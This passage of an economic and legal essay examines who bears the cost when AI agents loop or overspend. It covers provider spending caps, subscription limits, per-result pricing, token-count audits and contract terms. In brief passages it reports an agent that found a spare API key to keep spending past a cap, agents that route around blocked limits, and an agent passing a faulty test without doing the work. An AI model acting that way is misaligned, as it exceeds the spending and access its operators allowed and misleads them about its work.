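Other large providers also offer a mix of real cut-offs and warnings. OpenAI and Anthropic had hard caps before Google did, according to PPC Land, and Digital Matters' *AI API Spending Limits* (2026) covers hard caps at all three. Calling a limit a hard cap doesn't guarantee that it will stop spending, as the OpenAI customer with the $600 limit discovered. Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, has long had an automatic cut-off for accounts that run on free or included credit, but has not offered it to customers who pay by usage.

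| Control | Does it stop spending? | Delay | Scope | Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google tier cap | Yes, but upgrades raise it | — | Billing account | On |
| Google project cap | Yes, with exceptions for agent and batch jobs | About 10 minutes | Project | Off |
| Google Cloud spend cap | Yes, for new requests | Minutes for AI services | One service in one project | Off |
| Google prepaid balance | Yes, unless it reloads automatically | Minutes | Billing account | On for most new customers |
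| OpenAI hard limit | Yes, once recorded spending reaches it | — | Organisation or project | Off |
| OpenAI spending alert | No | — | Organisation or project | Off |
| Anthropic monthly limit | Yes | — | Organisation or workspace | Customer chooses the amount |
| AWS budget | Only if the customer adds an action | Up to 24 hours | Account or part of one | Off |
| AWS Bedrock session limit | Yes | — | One agent session | Off |
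| Azure budget | Only if the customer adds an action | About a day | Subscription or part of one | Off |
| Azure spending limit | Yes | — | Accounts on free or included credit | On |

A dash marks a delay for which there is no reliable figure.

Only the Bedrock limit applies to a single run, while the rest cover a month's spending or a prepaid balance. Each control that is on by default limits how much a customer can use without having shown an ability to pay. Google describes its tiers as a way to manage load and share access fairly, but a cap that rises with payment history also protects Google against bad debts. The defaults give the least protection to an established customer with a good card whose agent gets stuck.

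### The case against automatic cut-offs

Some customers are running a business, which gives providers a serious reason not to cut them off by default. In *Gemini API 429 RESOURCE_EXHAUSTED*, a customer describes a live application that Google blocked for exceeding its monthly cap. The customer had spent $226.97 and had just paid another $41.30 to qualify for Tier 2. One page showed the new $2,000 cap while another still showed Tier 1, and the application stayed down. Donald, another customer on Google's forum, objected to the compulsory caps altogether and asked why Google couldn't "just charge us and let us pay".

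How much this matters depends on what share of cut-offs stop genuine work. Suppose a wrongful cut-off costs a business $2,000 in lost sales and a justified one saves $500 in wasted charges. The cap then helps customers overall if fewer than one in five cut-offs is wrongful. A cap at five times an account's usual monthly spending could probably meet that standard for hobbyists and small firms, and a fast-growing business could turn it off in advance. It would work less well for seasonal businesses, whose spending in their busiest month may look like that of a runaway agent.

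Restoring service faster would also reduce the cost of mistaken shutoffs. Google lets customers lift their Cloud spending cap with one click, but service may take up to an hour to recover. An online shop could lose more money in that hour than it would have spent by exceeding the cap.

The objection is weaker if the customer can override the cut-off. It is weaker still as a defence of automatic upgrades, because Google already imposes a hard cap on every tier and has accepted that some paying customers will hit it. Google could email customers when they qualify for a higher tier and raise the cap only after they click to approve it, which would have kept Davies at the $2,000 cap. Customers who need the capacity would wait a few minutes, or overnight if the email arrived at 2 a.m.

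A cap can work from an estimate of spending, which weakens the other argument against default caps, that live metering is expensive. An exact bill takes longer because it requires discounts, credits, taxes and records from many systems. Nambi (2026) reports in *Detect early and enforce firmly with Google Cloud's enhanced cost controls* that Google's caps for AI services trigger within minutes, even though ordinary billing data can take hours. The caps estimate spending by multiplying use by the list price and ignoring discounts. The dollar rate limit also requires Google to estimate spending almost immediately, since it covers only the last ten minutes. For model use, at least, Google has already paid for most of the metering that a default cap would need.

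The estimates can cause errors. In November 2026, Google was selling Gemini 4 Carbon at half price by returning half the money as credits. Since the Cloud cap ignores credits, a $100 cap on that model would have stopped a customer after about $50 of real spending. Stopping early is inconvenient, but it protects the customer from overspending.

Spending on rented machines and storage is harder to cap. Switching off a server can destroy unsaved work, and storage charges stop completely only when the data is deleted. Cutting off these services by default could do much more damage than the bill, so Google has good reason to leave them running when an account reaches its limit, but that doesn't justify letting an agent start new ones.

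None of this justifies charging the customer for the delay. Google chose the billing system and only Google can make it faster, yet it charges customers for any usage over their caps before the system registers it. If Google covered that overshoot, a ten-minute delay would cost it at most about $10 per incident at Tier 1 and $50 at Tier 2, at list prices, on accounts with the dollar limit. Its actual computing costs would be lower. A few customers would start heavy jobs just below their caps to get ten free minutes, but Google could prevent most of that by forgiving only one overshoot per account each year.

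## Flat subscriptions and payment per result, where the seller pays for wasted work

A seller that charges a flat monthly price pays for the kind of overshoot that Google passes on to its customers, because the customer's bill is the same whether an agent runs for ten minutes or all week. A seller that charges per finished result is in a similar position, because it earns nothing from a run that doesn't produce one. Both should therefore want agents to stop on time. When agents became expensive to serve, though, flat-rate sellers mostly responded by limiting use or charging for it, neither of which requires agents to waste less.

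### Anthropic's limits on its flat plans

Anthropic's Claude subscriptions cost up to $200 a month and include Claude Code. Until August 2025, they limited use in each five-hour session, which restricted the speed of use more than the total. A developer who used up two sessions' allowance on each of five working days would use ten a week, while an agent that never stopped could use all 33.6 sessions in the week for the same price.

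In July 2025, Anthropic announced additional weekly limits that would start on 28 August and, it estimated, affect fewer than 5% of subscribers. Willison (2025) quotes its explanation that some customers were running Claude Code "continuously in the background, 24/7", and that one had used "tens of thousands" of dollars' worth on a $200 plan. Even $20,000 of usage would be 100 times the price of that plan, though it presumably cost Anthropic less than the list price to provide. Anthropic also told VentureBeat that people were sharing accounts and reselling access. Many developers objected that the limits punished them for the actions of a few.

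None of these reasons involves an agent that failed to stop. The $200 customer may have wanted everything the agents produced, and anyone reselling access presumably had buyers. Whether the work is useful matters little to Anthropic, because it takes up the same processors either way. A weekly limit reduces both useful and useless work without anyone having to find out which runs are stuck.

The limit also shifts part of the loss from a stuck run back to the customer, who loses time instead of money. If a loop uses up the week's allowance on Tuesday, the customer has to wait for the reset. That gives the customer some reason to watch the agent, while Anthropic still pays for the computing up to a known maximum. This is a fairly sensible split for a loss that both sides can help prevent.

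### Agents that Anthropic did not write

In early April 2026, Anthropic stopped letting subscribers use their allowance in outside agent tools such as OpenClaw, an open-source program that can run agents around the clock. Subscribers could still connect these tools to Claude if they paid separately. Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026) quotes Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code: "Our subscriptions weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools." The Next Web (2026) put the increase in some users' costs at up to 50 times. The Decoder (2026) reported that Anthropic offered a one-time credit equal to a month's subscription. That credit would cover 2% of the first month's bill for someone whose costs rose from $20 a month to $1,000.

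This moved the cost of a runaway run from Anthropic to the customer. There is a reasonable case for it under Calabresi's test, because Anthropic can't put a step limit in a program that somebody else wrote, while the tool's developers can, and its users can turn the tool off. Anthropic kept covering the use of Claude Code, whose loop it controls. But it also had a commercial motive, since Cherny said the company was giving priority to customers of its own products and API.

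In May, Anthropic proposed a separate monthly credit for automated use, worth $20 to $200 depending on the plan, according to eWeek's *Claude Agent Users Face New Monthly Credit Caps in the Coming Weeks*. The credit would have covered scripts that run Claude Code and outside apps built with Anthropic's toolkit, the Agent SDK. Once it ran out, the agent would have stopped unless the customer had agreed to pay API rates. Anthropic paused the change on 15 June. According to its *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026), all of this use still counts against the ordinary subscription limits. But Anthropic's terms bar outside developers from routing requests through their users' plan logins, so customers may struggle to tell which outside tools the flat price covers.

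### The rules in late 2026

Anthropic has since loosened the weekly limits. It raised them by 50% from 13 May to 31 August (Anthropic, 2026). *Anthropic raises Claude Code weekly limits by 25% for paid plans* (Saini, 2026) reports a permanent 25% rise on 14 September. If both percentages start from the same base, customers now get about a sixth less than they did over the summer. The plans are still generous. Willison reported using about $1,000 worth of Claude a month on a $100 subscription.

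At the end of October, Anthropic dropped the five-hour limit for verified accounts on its $200 plan, now called Ultra, but kept the weekly allowance unchanged (EconoTimes, *Claude Drops Five-Hour Cap for Verified Ultra Subscribers*, 2026). The change suits people with long jobs, but a stuck agent no longer has to pause between sessions and can use up a week's allowance in one stretch. The most Anthropic can lose per week stays the same, while the customer has less time to notice the problem.

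A subscriber who reaches a limit can continue on "usage credits" at API rates, but only after turning them on and buying some. Under Anthropic's *Manage usage credits for paid Claude plans*, paid use then continues until it reaches the customer's monthly limit, or until the balance runs out if automatic reload is off. The customer can set the monthly limit to "unlimited". Anthropic refunds used credits only for fraud or where the law requires it. If the credits stay off, a runaway agent costs the subscriber no extra money unless it finds an API key, as happened in the July case.

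Anthropic warns that its notice about an approaching limit may still be on screen when free use ends and paid use begins, so "it can look like you've been cut off". A customer who sees the notice and walks away could leave an agent running at API rates. Anthropic could easily fix this by pausing the agent when paid use begins and asking the customer how much more to spend.

### Cursor and GitHub Copilot start metering

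Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, moved to metered billing earlier, in June 2025, when it replaced the 500 fast requests in its $20 monthly plan with $20 of model use at API prices. In *Clarifying our pricing* (2025), Cursor explained that the hardest requests cost it about ten times as much as simple ones. Many customers had misunderstood the change, and Cursor refunded unexpected charges from the first few weeks.

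GitHub, which sells the coding assistant Copilot, followed on 1 June 2026. Copilot's old allowance also counted requests, so a quick question and an agent session lasting several hours could cost a customer the same. GitHub (2026) said it had absorbed much of the rising cost and could no longer sustain this. The $10 plan now includes $10 of credits, which are used up based on how many tokens the customer uses. Customers who run out must now stop or pay, whereas before they could continue on a cheaper model. Companies can set budgets for the whole firm, a department or a single employee.

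A company can also pool its employees' credits, which keeps unused allowances from going to waste but lets one employee's agent use up everyone's credits. A firm with 100 Copilot Business seats at $19 has a pool of $1,900 a month. The $6-a-minute loop from the Gemini example would use up one employee's $19 in about three minutes and the whole pool in a little over five hours. A budget for each employee prevents this, but an administrator has to set it.

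Metering can reduce waste if customers see the charges in time and know what to change, but it shifts the risk to them either way. Before June, a useless three-hour Copilot session cost GitHub money, so GitHub had a reason to make the agent stop sooner. Now the session uses up credits the customer has already bought, and may then bring GitHub extra revenue. GitHub did not estimate how much of the cost it had absorbed came from wasted work, so its announcement is evidence that heavy sessions were expensive, but not that metering made agents waste less.

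### Uber's budget and the $500 million month

Large companies have faced the same problem on a bigger scale. Anthropic's Enterprise plan charges a fee per seat plus usage at API rates (ProPakistani, 2026). Because the employer pays, rather than the employee who starts the agent, the company has to give its staff another reason to economise.

Uber at first did the opposite, encouraging staff to use AI tools as much as possible and ranking engineers on leaderboards by how much they used them. A few months into 2026, its technology chief, Praveen Neppalli Naga, said the company had already spent its AI budget for the year, according to The Information's *Uber CTO Shows How Claude Code Can Blow Up AI Budgets*.

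Uber then limited each employee to $1,500 a month per coding tool, as Bloomberg's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026) reported in June. Willison calculates that an engineer who reached the limit on two tools every month would cost $36,000 a year, about 11% of an Uber engineer's median pay. The cap would stop the $6-a-minute loop after about four hours, but it would also cut off an engineer who had spent $1,500 on excellent work by the 20th of the month.

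In August, Naga wrote that the cost per token had fallen even though four times as many employees were using the most advanced tools. Rogelberg (2026), in *After blowing through its entire 2026 AI budget in months*, reports that Uber achieved this by improving its caching, changing the default model, testing new models for efficiency and letting engineers see their hourly costs. Uber had a reason to look for these savings because it was paying. But a lower price per token doesn't guarantee a lower bill, and Naga did not say whether total use had gone up or down. Rogelberg also cites an estimate by the consultancy Bain that token costs halved over a year while consumption grew by 450%. A company that matched both figures would spend 2.75 times as much as before.

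Axios' *AI sticker shock hits corporate America* (2026) reports a much larger figure from an unnamed AI consultant, who said an unnamed client had spent half a billion dollars in one month after failing to limit employees' use of Claude. Axios gave the claim one sentence, and later retellings added no evidence. At Anthropic's own average of $13 per developer per active day, it would take about 1.8 million developers to spend that much in 21 working days. At Uber's cap of $1,500, it would take 333,000 employees who all reached the limit. A smaller group running large numbers of agents could also have spent that much, but the figure is too weakly supported to use as evidence of what agents cost.

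If the story is true, the client could have prevented most of the loss in minutes, because Anthropic already let administrators set limits for each user and for the whole organisation. But Anthropic could have noticed the total without knowing what the agents were doing, and phoning the client in the first week would have cost it almost nothing. Axios doesn't mention a refund or any later change by the client.

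### Heavy use is not the same as failure to stop

Neither report describes an agent that failed to stop. Uber had asked for heavy use, and a leaderboard that rewards token use makes even a pointless run look like an achievement. A technology chief told Axios that employees were using AI models to check the weather. This wastes money, but a stop control would not help because each query ends as soon as the model replies.

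A company could separate the two problems by looking at the cost of each run. Suppose 1,000 engineers spend $1,000 each in a month. If each of them made 200 runs at $5, the company has to decide whether the work is worth $5 a run. If instead the usual run costs $2 and 1,200 stuck runs cost $500 each, the stuck runs account for $600,000 of the $1 million, and a $25 budget per run would remove most of that. Companies tend to publish total spending and cost per token, which look the same in both cases.

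The difference also matters for refunds, since a seller that refunded heavy use would be giving away work that the customer wanted.

### Payment per resolved conversation

Some sellers of customer-service agents charge for results. Intercom, for example, charges $0.99 for each conversation that its agent Fin resolves. Intercom counts a conversation as resolved if the customer confirms that the answer helped, or leaves after Fin's last answer without asking for more help. It charges at most once per conversation, however many questions the customer asks.

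Salesforce, a business software company, launched its Agentforce agents in 2024 at $2 per conversation, whether or not the agent solved the problem. In May 2025 it added a price of $0.10 per action, such as looking up an order or updating a record. Sierra, a start-up that builds service agents for large companies, agrees with each client on a billable result, such as a solved problem or a customer persuaded not to cancel. It usually charges nothing for an unresolved conversation, and it doesn't publish its prices.

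These schemes divide the cost of a loop very differently. Suppose an agent gets stuck and takes 100 actions in one conversation. Each action costs the vendor five cents in model calls, for a total of $5. The table assumes that every repeated step counts as a billable action, and that a vendor charging by the token charges twice its own cost.

| How the client pays | Client's charge | Vendor's profit or loss |
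|---|---|---|
| $0.99 per resolution, and the agent finally resolves it | $0.99 | −$4.01 |
| $0.99 per resolution, and it doesn't | $0 | −$5.00 |
| $2 per conversation | $2.00 | −$3.00 |
| $0.10 per action | $10.00 | +$5.00 |
| By the token | $10.00 | +$5.00 |

Unlike payment per result, payment per action has the same effect as metered billing when an agent loops, because the vendor earns more the longer the agent is stuck.

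A vendor paid per resolution has a financial reason to end the loop. If it handles 10 million conversations a year and one in 1,000 gets stuck like this, the loops cost it $50,000. Handing the customer to a person after 20 actions would limit the cost of each loop to $1 and save $40,000. If half of the stuck conversations would eventually have ended in a resolution, the vendor would lose about $5,000 in fees and still come out $35,000 ahead. Under token billing, the same limit would reduce the vendor's profit by $40,000.

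The vendor usually pays for model use by the token, so the model provider still earns money from the loop. But the vendor, which now bears the cost, wrote the loop and can change it for every client at once. As a large customer, it can also press the provider for better limits, the kind of bargaining that Calabresi and Melamed's fallback rule is meant to encourage.

### Stopping too early and avoiding hard cases

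Payment per result can make an agent give up too soon. In the example, the vendor gains from another five-cent action only if it has more than about a 5% chance of earning the $0.99 fee. If the client would otherwise pay an employee $6 to handle the problem, the action is worth five cents whenever its chance of success is above 0.8%. When the chance is between those two figures, the vendor saves money by handing over the problem, even though the agent should have kept trying.

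Some hard cases aren't profitable for the vendor to attempt. If a complicated insurance question takes 40 actions, the vendor spends $2 to earn $0.99. The vendor does better by passing the question straight to a person, even though the agent would save the client about $5. A higher fee for hard questions would help, but the two sides would have to agree on which questions are hard, and the vendor would earn more by classifying more of them as hard.

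This is a bigger obstacle for coding agents, whose costs vary more. Bai and colleagues' software tasks included some that no model solved. If an attempt costs c and succeeds with probability q, a vendor paid only for successes must charge at least c/q to break even. At $2 per attempt and a 70% success rate, the break-even price is $2.86. For a client with easy tasks and a 95% success rate, it would be only $2.11, so that client may prefer to buy tokens. The vendor is then left with harder tasks and has to raise its price, which drives away more clients.

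### Disputes over what counts as solved

Payment per result leads to disputes over what counts as a result. Fin counts someone who gives up and closes the window the same way as someone who gets a good answer and leaves. If the agent handles 1,000 conversations and the vendor counts 600 as resolved, but 100 of those customers gave up, the client pays $99 for nothing and has 100 annoyed customers. A vendor can increase the count by making it hard to find a human, or by making the agent sound more certain than it should so that people stop asking.

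Clients can check the count by contacting a sample of the people who left silently, or by counting how many return with the same problem within a week. A contract could cancel the fee for anyone who returns. Automatic tests of success also need checking, because an agent may pass a faulty test without doing the work, as with Bhardwaj and colleagues' empty account book.

The person seeking help is also an outsider to this contract. If an agent keeps someone in a circular conversation for an hour, the vendor spends a few dollars on computing and may lose its fee, but nobody compensates the person for the hour. Payment per result doesn't help other outsiders either, such as DN42's volunteers.

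### Can customers trust the token count?

Customers usually have to accept the seller's token count, even though counting tokens looks more objective than judging results. The same text can often be split into tokens in more than one way. "Overnight" could be one token, or two: "over" and "night". The customer sees the same word either way and can't tell how many tokens the model used.

*Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) shows that a fixed price per token rewards a provider for reporting that the model's output was split into more tokens than it really was. Requiring the provider to disclose the probabilities behind the model's choices makes cheating harder, because an unlikely split would look suspicious. Finding the most profitable split that still looks plausible is computationally hard, but a simple shortcut, tested on open Llama, Gemma and Ministral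 models, found longer splits that looked plausible and earned more than it cost to run. The tests show that a provider could overcharge in this way, but give no evidence that any company does.

Their remedy is to charge by the character. The incentive disappears only if "overnight" costs the same as "over" plus "night", and the same holds for every other way of dividing the word, down to single letters. Only a price that is the sum of the prices of the individual characters meets that condition. Charging this way would make some tokens more profitable than others, but a provider could set the rate to keep its average margin.

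Auditing is another option. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2025) describes a test in which an independent auditor sends requests to a provider and checks the reported token counts. The test detected dishonest reporting within about 70 replies, with less than a 5% chance of accusing an honest provider. Hidden reasoning is harder to audit because the customer never sees the text. In *CoIn* (Sun and colleagues, 2025), the provider commits to a coded fingerprint of each hidden token, so that an auditor can check the number of hidden tokens and whether their content is relevant. This method caught up to 94.7% of inflated counts, but it needs the provider's cooperation.

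A provider paid by the token can count tokens honestly and still deliver a worse product. Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen (2024), in *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts*, point out that it can quietly use a cheaper model and keep the difference. They propose contracts that pay according to the measured quality of the text, which again raises the problem of agreeing on a test.

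Neither character pricing nor an audit would have flagged most of the runaway bills in the earlier cases, because a stuck agent actually reads and writes the tokens on the invoice. A loop that uses 160 million tokens passes the audit, and the customer owes the full amount.

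## What standard service contracts say about runaway charges

When an agent gets stuck in a loop, the customer owes the full price of the usage under a contract, usually one accepted with a click. The seller measures the usage, and the customer pays for it whether or not it achieved anything. OpenAI's support staff relied on such terms when they turned down the customer whose Codex agent had found a spare key. The contracts leave customers a few grounds for disputing charges, mainly when spending continues after a cap should have stopped it.

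### Who answers for the account

AWS (2026) makes customers responsible for everything that happens under their accounts, authorised or not, except to the extent that AWS's own breach of the agreement caused it. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* has a similar rule without the exception. Because the rule covers all activity on the account, the DN42 operator's argument that the agent made the mistake, not a human, fails under the contract, whether or not software can be an "agent" in the legal sense.

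The table compares the business terms of four large sellers. OpenAI's current agreement took effect on 1 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks contract changes. Entries with an asterisk come from the May 2025 version it replaced. The Google column combines wording from mid-2025 with later changes.

| Clause | AWS | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
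| Version | 1 June 2026 | As posted in November 2026 | 1 January 2026, or May 2025* | Mid-2025, with changes to October 2026 |
| Who answers for use | Customer, unless AWS's breach caused it | Customer | Customer* | Customer |
| Refunds | No general right | No general right | None, unless the law or the agreement provides for one | For billing errors, as credit |
| Deadline to dispute a bill | None in the fees clause | None for invoices | 30 days from the invoice* | Before payment is due |
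| Warranty | None ("as is") | None ("as is") | Service matches its documentation* | None, as far as the law allows |
| Ceiling on liability | 12 months' fees for the service involved | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees |
| Agents | General rule applies | General rule applies | Customer must supervise them and set limits | Usage rules and indemnity cover them |

AWS, Anthropic and OpenAI also exclude liability for lost profits and other indirect losses, such as the sales an online shop misses while its website is down.

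OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, has the most detailed clause on agents, which covers an agent feature called dots and others like it. Customers are responsible for what these agents do and must provide oversight "appropriate to the task and its potential consequences", which includes setting limits and reviewing what the agents have done. They must also monitor their accounts and promptly report any payment errors to the bank or payment provider. These terms override the main agreement where the two conflict.

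Part of this clause is defensible, since only the customer knows what a task is worth. But the clause doesn't in turn require OpenAI to provide spending limits that work. The July customer had set a $600 limit and still owed $812.47.

In October 2026, Google extended its usage restrictions to AI agents, including a ban on using them to avoid fees, according to an automated summary by ConductAtlas. A loop that runs up fees doesn't break that rule, but an agent that finds a way around a limit might. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's agreement had a similar ban on getting around usage limits, and a customer who broke it lost the agreement's protection against claims for indirect losses. An agent that tries another route whenever one is blocked could put its operator in breach of such terms.

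### A $20,000 weekend

A hypothetical bill shows how much these clauses leave open. A firm normally spends $5,000 a month with one of these sellers, and spent $60,000 over the past year. It gives an agent its own project with a $10,000 spending cap. On a Friday evening, the agent gets stuck in a loop that runs for 48 hours at a steady $417 an hour. The cap should have stopped it after a day but didn't, so the bill is $20,000.

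The firm owes the first $10,000 under all four contracts, because it authorised spending up to that amount and the seller supplied the service. The dispute is over the second $10,000.

The firm's best claim is under OpenAI's May 2025 terms, in which OpenAI promised that the service would match its documentation in all material respects. If OpenAI told customers in the documentation that requests would fail at the cap, processing them for another full day looks like a breach. A firm that pays by invoice could object within 30 days, pay the $10,000 it accepts and hold back the rest. OpenAI charged interest only on undisputed overdue amounts.

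If OpenAI's documentation described the cap as a limit on recorded spending, OpenAI could argue that the cap worked and the spending was recorded late. OpenAI gives no warranty for beta services, so the warranty claim would also fail if the agent or the cap was still in beta.

A firm that has already paid by card or with prepaid credit can't withhold payment, so it would need a refund. Under the 2026 agreement, as quoted by ConductAtlas, fees are still non-refundable unless the law requires a refund or the agreement specifically permits one. OpenAI's *Service credit terms* (2026) makes sales of credit final and leaves customers solely responsible for checking that the right amount has left their balance. Small customers, who have the least money to spare, are more likely to pay this way and so have the least bargaining power in a dispute.

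Under Anthropic's terms, the firm owes the fees its account incurs at the published rates, "unless otherwise agreed by the parties". The firm could argue that Anthropic agreed otherwise by offering a spending limit and letting the firm choose the amount. But the phrase probably refers to the rates, and another clause requires both sides to sign any amendment that Anthropic doesn't make itself. The firm could also claim damages because the limit failed, but Anthropic supplies its services "as is" and excludes liability for lost "anticipated savings", which might include the money a working limit would have saved.

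A dispute with Anthropic starts with 45 days of informal talks. After that, either side can take it to a single arbitrator in San Francisco, or in Dublin for customers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. Customers also give up the right to join a class action. Few firms would pay a lawyer to argue over $10,000 on those terms, though many customers with the same broken cap might together have a claim worth pursuing.

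Google Cloud gives credit for billing inaccuracies that it finds to be its own fault. The firm would have to argue that a charge made after the cap is inaccurate, even though the agent used the tokens. Google's stated ten-minute delay helps that argument a little, because it accounts for only $69 of the second $10,000. But Google's open-ended exception for agent sessions could cover the rest.

The firm also has to complain before payment is due. Google expects card customers to pay as soon as it charges them, which may leave them almost no time to complain. If the firm won, it would get $10,000 in credit, or two months of its normal use. Google Cloud (2026) also lists a section headed "No Refunds" among the October 2025 changes.

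AWS's terms are the hardest for the firm to use. The exception for AWS's own breach helps only if the firm can point to a promise AWS broke, and a service sold "as is" comes with few promises. The firm must also pay what it owes "without setoff or counterclaim", so it can't deduct money it believes AWS owes it. It would probably have to pay the full $20,000 and then try to recover half. AWS may charge 1.5% a month on late payments, which would be $150 a month on the disputed half.

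Courts can refuse to enforce some unfair terms, especially against consumers. In September 2025, AWS revised its liability clauses to refer to legal limits and made further changes for customers in the European Union, according to AWS's *What's Changed* (2026). Anthropic's commercial terms cover API keys and exclude consumer use, so a hobbyist who buys a key accepts a contract written for businesses.

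### What the ceiling on liability does

The liability ceiling in this example is $60,000, assuming that all the firm's past fees were for the same service. It does not limit the firm's bill. AWS and OpenAI both exempt the customer's duty to pay for use from the ceiling, so if the agent had spent $200,000, the firm would owe $200,000. Anthropic's ceiling applies to damages, which normally would not include an unpaid bill because that is a debt.

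The $60,000 ceiling doesn't help the seller much with the bill either, because the disputed $10,000 is well below it. A ceiling could matter for a new customer who has paid only $3,000, if an arbitrator treats the claim as one for damages. That customer would do better to argue that the charge was never owed than to ask for compensation for a faulty cap.

The ceiling matters far more if the agent does other damage. If the looping agent also overwrote the firm's order database, the firm might lose $250,000 in sales while its shop was closed and spend $40,000 rebuilding the records. AWS, Anthropic and OpenAI exclude lost profits. AWS also excludes the value of the customer's content, and Anthropic excludes lost data. Even if an arbitrator found the seller at fault and rejected these exclusions, the ceiling would limit the firm's recovery to $60,000 of its $290,000 loss.

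OpenAI's May 2025 terms removed the limit on liability for gross negligence and wilful misconduct. A customer might meet that test by proving that OpenAI knew a spending cap was failing and kept advertising it, but the evidence would be in OpenAI's internal records.

The contracts can make the customer pay the seller when outsiders bring claims. AWS customers must indemnify AWS, as far as the law permits, for legal costs and damages from claims that arise from their use of its services. The ceiling doesn't apply to this duty, so if the DN42 scan had gone ahead and a member had sued AWS over it, the operator could have owed far more than the $6,531 bill. AWS also charges for its employees' time when it has to answer a subpoena in such a case. Anthropic's indemnity is narrower, covering claims about the customer's inputs or prohibited uses and excluding claims to the extent that they arise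 from Anthropic's own breach.

The contracts therefore assign an external cost to the operator who set the agent to work, which is usually where Calabresi's test would put it. But an indemnity protects only the seller. It gives the outsider no new right to compensation, and it is worth little if the operator has no money.

### Refunds that the contract doesn't require

Sellers often refund or waive more than their contracts require. Cursor reportedly refunded a customer's $1,400 in full after a public complaint. The refund was a goodwill gesture, as were AWS's reduction of the DN42 bill and Google's waiver for Jesse Davies.

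Goodwill refunds protect customers who can attract attention. If 100 customers each have a $1,400 runaway bill, and ten complain publicly and are fully refunded, the seller returns $14,000 of $140,000, or 10%. The vendor in the opening example also refunded 10%, which was far too little to make a control pay for itself. A few full refunds can therefore look generous and still leave the seller better off without the control.

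Public refunds may also weaken the pressure from other buyers that Polinsky and Shavell count on to make products safer. A seller that refunds its loudest critics early gives them less reason to keep warning others, and this can cost far less than refunding everyone.

Discretionary refunds leave customers with a reason to set a budget, since they can't count on getting their money back. They also let sellers consider hardship and turn down people who run expensive jobs and then claim that the agent was stuck. But a published rule that refunds only the charges above a preset cap would also encourage budgeting and deal with false claims, and it would reach customers who never thought to complain.

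A refund for one runaway charge doesn't entitle the customer to another. Under Anthropic's terms, the company keeps a right even if it chooses not to enforce it. AWS's agreement overrides anything AWS staff told the customer beforehand, including an assurance that a spending cap would hold. AWS can also change the agreement by posting a new version online.

### Terms that a large customer can ask for

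Larger buyers can sometimes replace the standard terms. Google's online terms don't apply to customers who have signed a separate offline version, and OpenAI has used a version of its agreement for US government customers who buy through federal supply contracts. A buyer has to get the change into the right document, though. AWS doesn't accept terms that a customer adds to a purchase order, so writing "maximum $10,000" on the order doesn't limit the bill.

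The clauses below are illustrations, applied to the same $20,000 weekend.

| Clause | What the seller would agree to | Effect on the bill | Likely objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling per task | No task costs more than $500 without approval | Firm owes $500 | It is hard to tell where one task ends and another begins |
| Cut-off time | Service stops within 15 minutes of reaching the cap | Firm has a claim for all but $104 of the overshoot | Usage records can arrive late |
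| Credit for overshoot | Seller credits any charges after those 15 minutes | Firm owes $10,104 | Customers may start large jobs just below the cap |
| Logs | Seller keeps a record of every paid call for 90 days | No direct saving, but the firm can prove when it passed the cap | Storage costs and privacy |
| Tested stop procedure | Both sides test the cut-off every three months | The test might have exposed the faulty cap | Staff time, and a risk of interrupting live work |
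| Indemnity | Seller covers outsiders' claims when its cut-off fails | None | The possible losses have no obvious limit |

The buyer needs the cut-off clause's 15 minutes to start when the agent uses the service, and needs the logs to show when that was. If the 15 minutes start when the seller records the spending, the clause barely protects the buyer against late records. A cap can act within seconds of the record and still be days late, as may have happened with Google's 92-hour research job.

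A contract that sets a ceiling per task also needs to define a task. If each sub-agent or retry counts as a new task, 40 of them could spend $20,000 without any of them passing a $500 ceiling. The simplest solution is to require every call to include an ID number for the overall task, and to count all calls with that number against one ceiling. This covers only one seller's services, so a buyer whose agents use several sellers still needs its own budget.

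Credits for overshoot would resemble the service credits that cloud companies already give when a service is unavailable for longer than they promised. Those credits work well for both sides because the failure is easy to measure and the seller knows roughly how much it could owe. A late cut-off is just as easy to measure. AWS gives at least 90 days' notice before it makes a service level agreement less favourable, but changes to its main agreement can take effect as soon as it posts them. A promise to cut off spending would therefore be safer in a service level agreement than in the main agreement.

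Sellers' stronger objection is that many customers' agents could fail at once. If a faulty update breaks the cap for 5,000 customers on the same weekend, and each is due a $10,000 credit, the seller owes $50 million. Sellers can budget for ordinary loops, which are spread over the year, but a shared fault is much harder to plan for. The credit could be limited to, for example, one month of the customer's usual fees. If every customer normally spent $5,000 a month, that would reduce the total to $25 million, but each would have to pay half of the overshoot.

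The seller could also point out that its price doesn't include insurance. A customer who pays $60,000 a year might lose $290,000 when a database is damaged. If one customer in 1,000 had such a loss each year, full cover would cost the seller $290 per customer, or about half a percent of the fees. That seems affordable, but the seller knows little about how much each customer could lose. Customers with the most to lose would have the most reason to choose a seller that offered full cover, which would raise that seller's costs.

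Sellers do accept uncapped liability for some intellectual property claims. If someone sues a customer because an AI model's output infringes a copyright, Anthropic will defend the customer and pay the damages, subject to some exclusions, and its liability cap doesn't apply. OpenAI made a similar promise in its May 2025 terms. AWS introduced uncapped protection against intellectual property claims in 2017 and gave it to all customers on its online agreement without negotiation.

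Sellers can reasonably treat the two risks differently, because they choose the training data that may lead to a copyright claim, whereas a loop can depend on how the customer worded the task. This is a good reason for sellers not to cover the first $10,000 in the example, but it doesn't apply to the second $10,000, because only the seller could make the cap work.

Most customers will never negotiate these terms. In the opening example, each customer's expected loss was $100 a year, which wouldn't pay for an hour of a lawyer's time. An agent vendor that buys model access for thousands of such customers has far more reason to hire a lawyer. It also needs negotiated protection, because the standard terms hold it responsible for its users. AWS treats anything a customer allows someone else to do as the customer's own action, and OpenAI's May 2025 terms made a business responsible for everyone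 who used the service through its application. If the vendor forgives a user's $1,400 bill, it still has to pay the model provider for the tokens.

Vendors that refund runaway charges or sell at a flat price have a direct interest in getting a firm cut-off from the provider. A vendor that passes the charges on with a markup has much less reason to ask for one. If it did obtain a credit for overshoot, it could keep the credit unless its contract with its own users required it to pass it on.

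## Liability law and insurance for losses caused by agents

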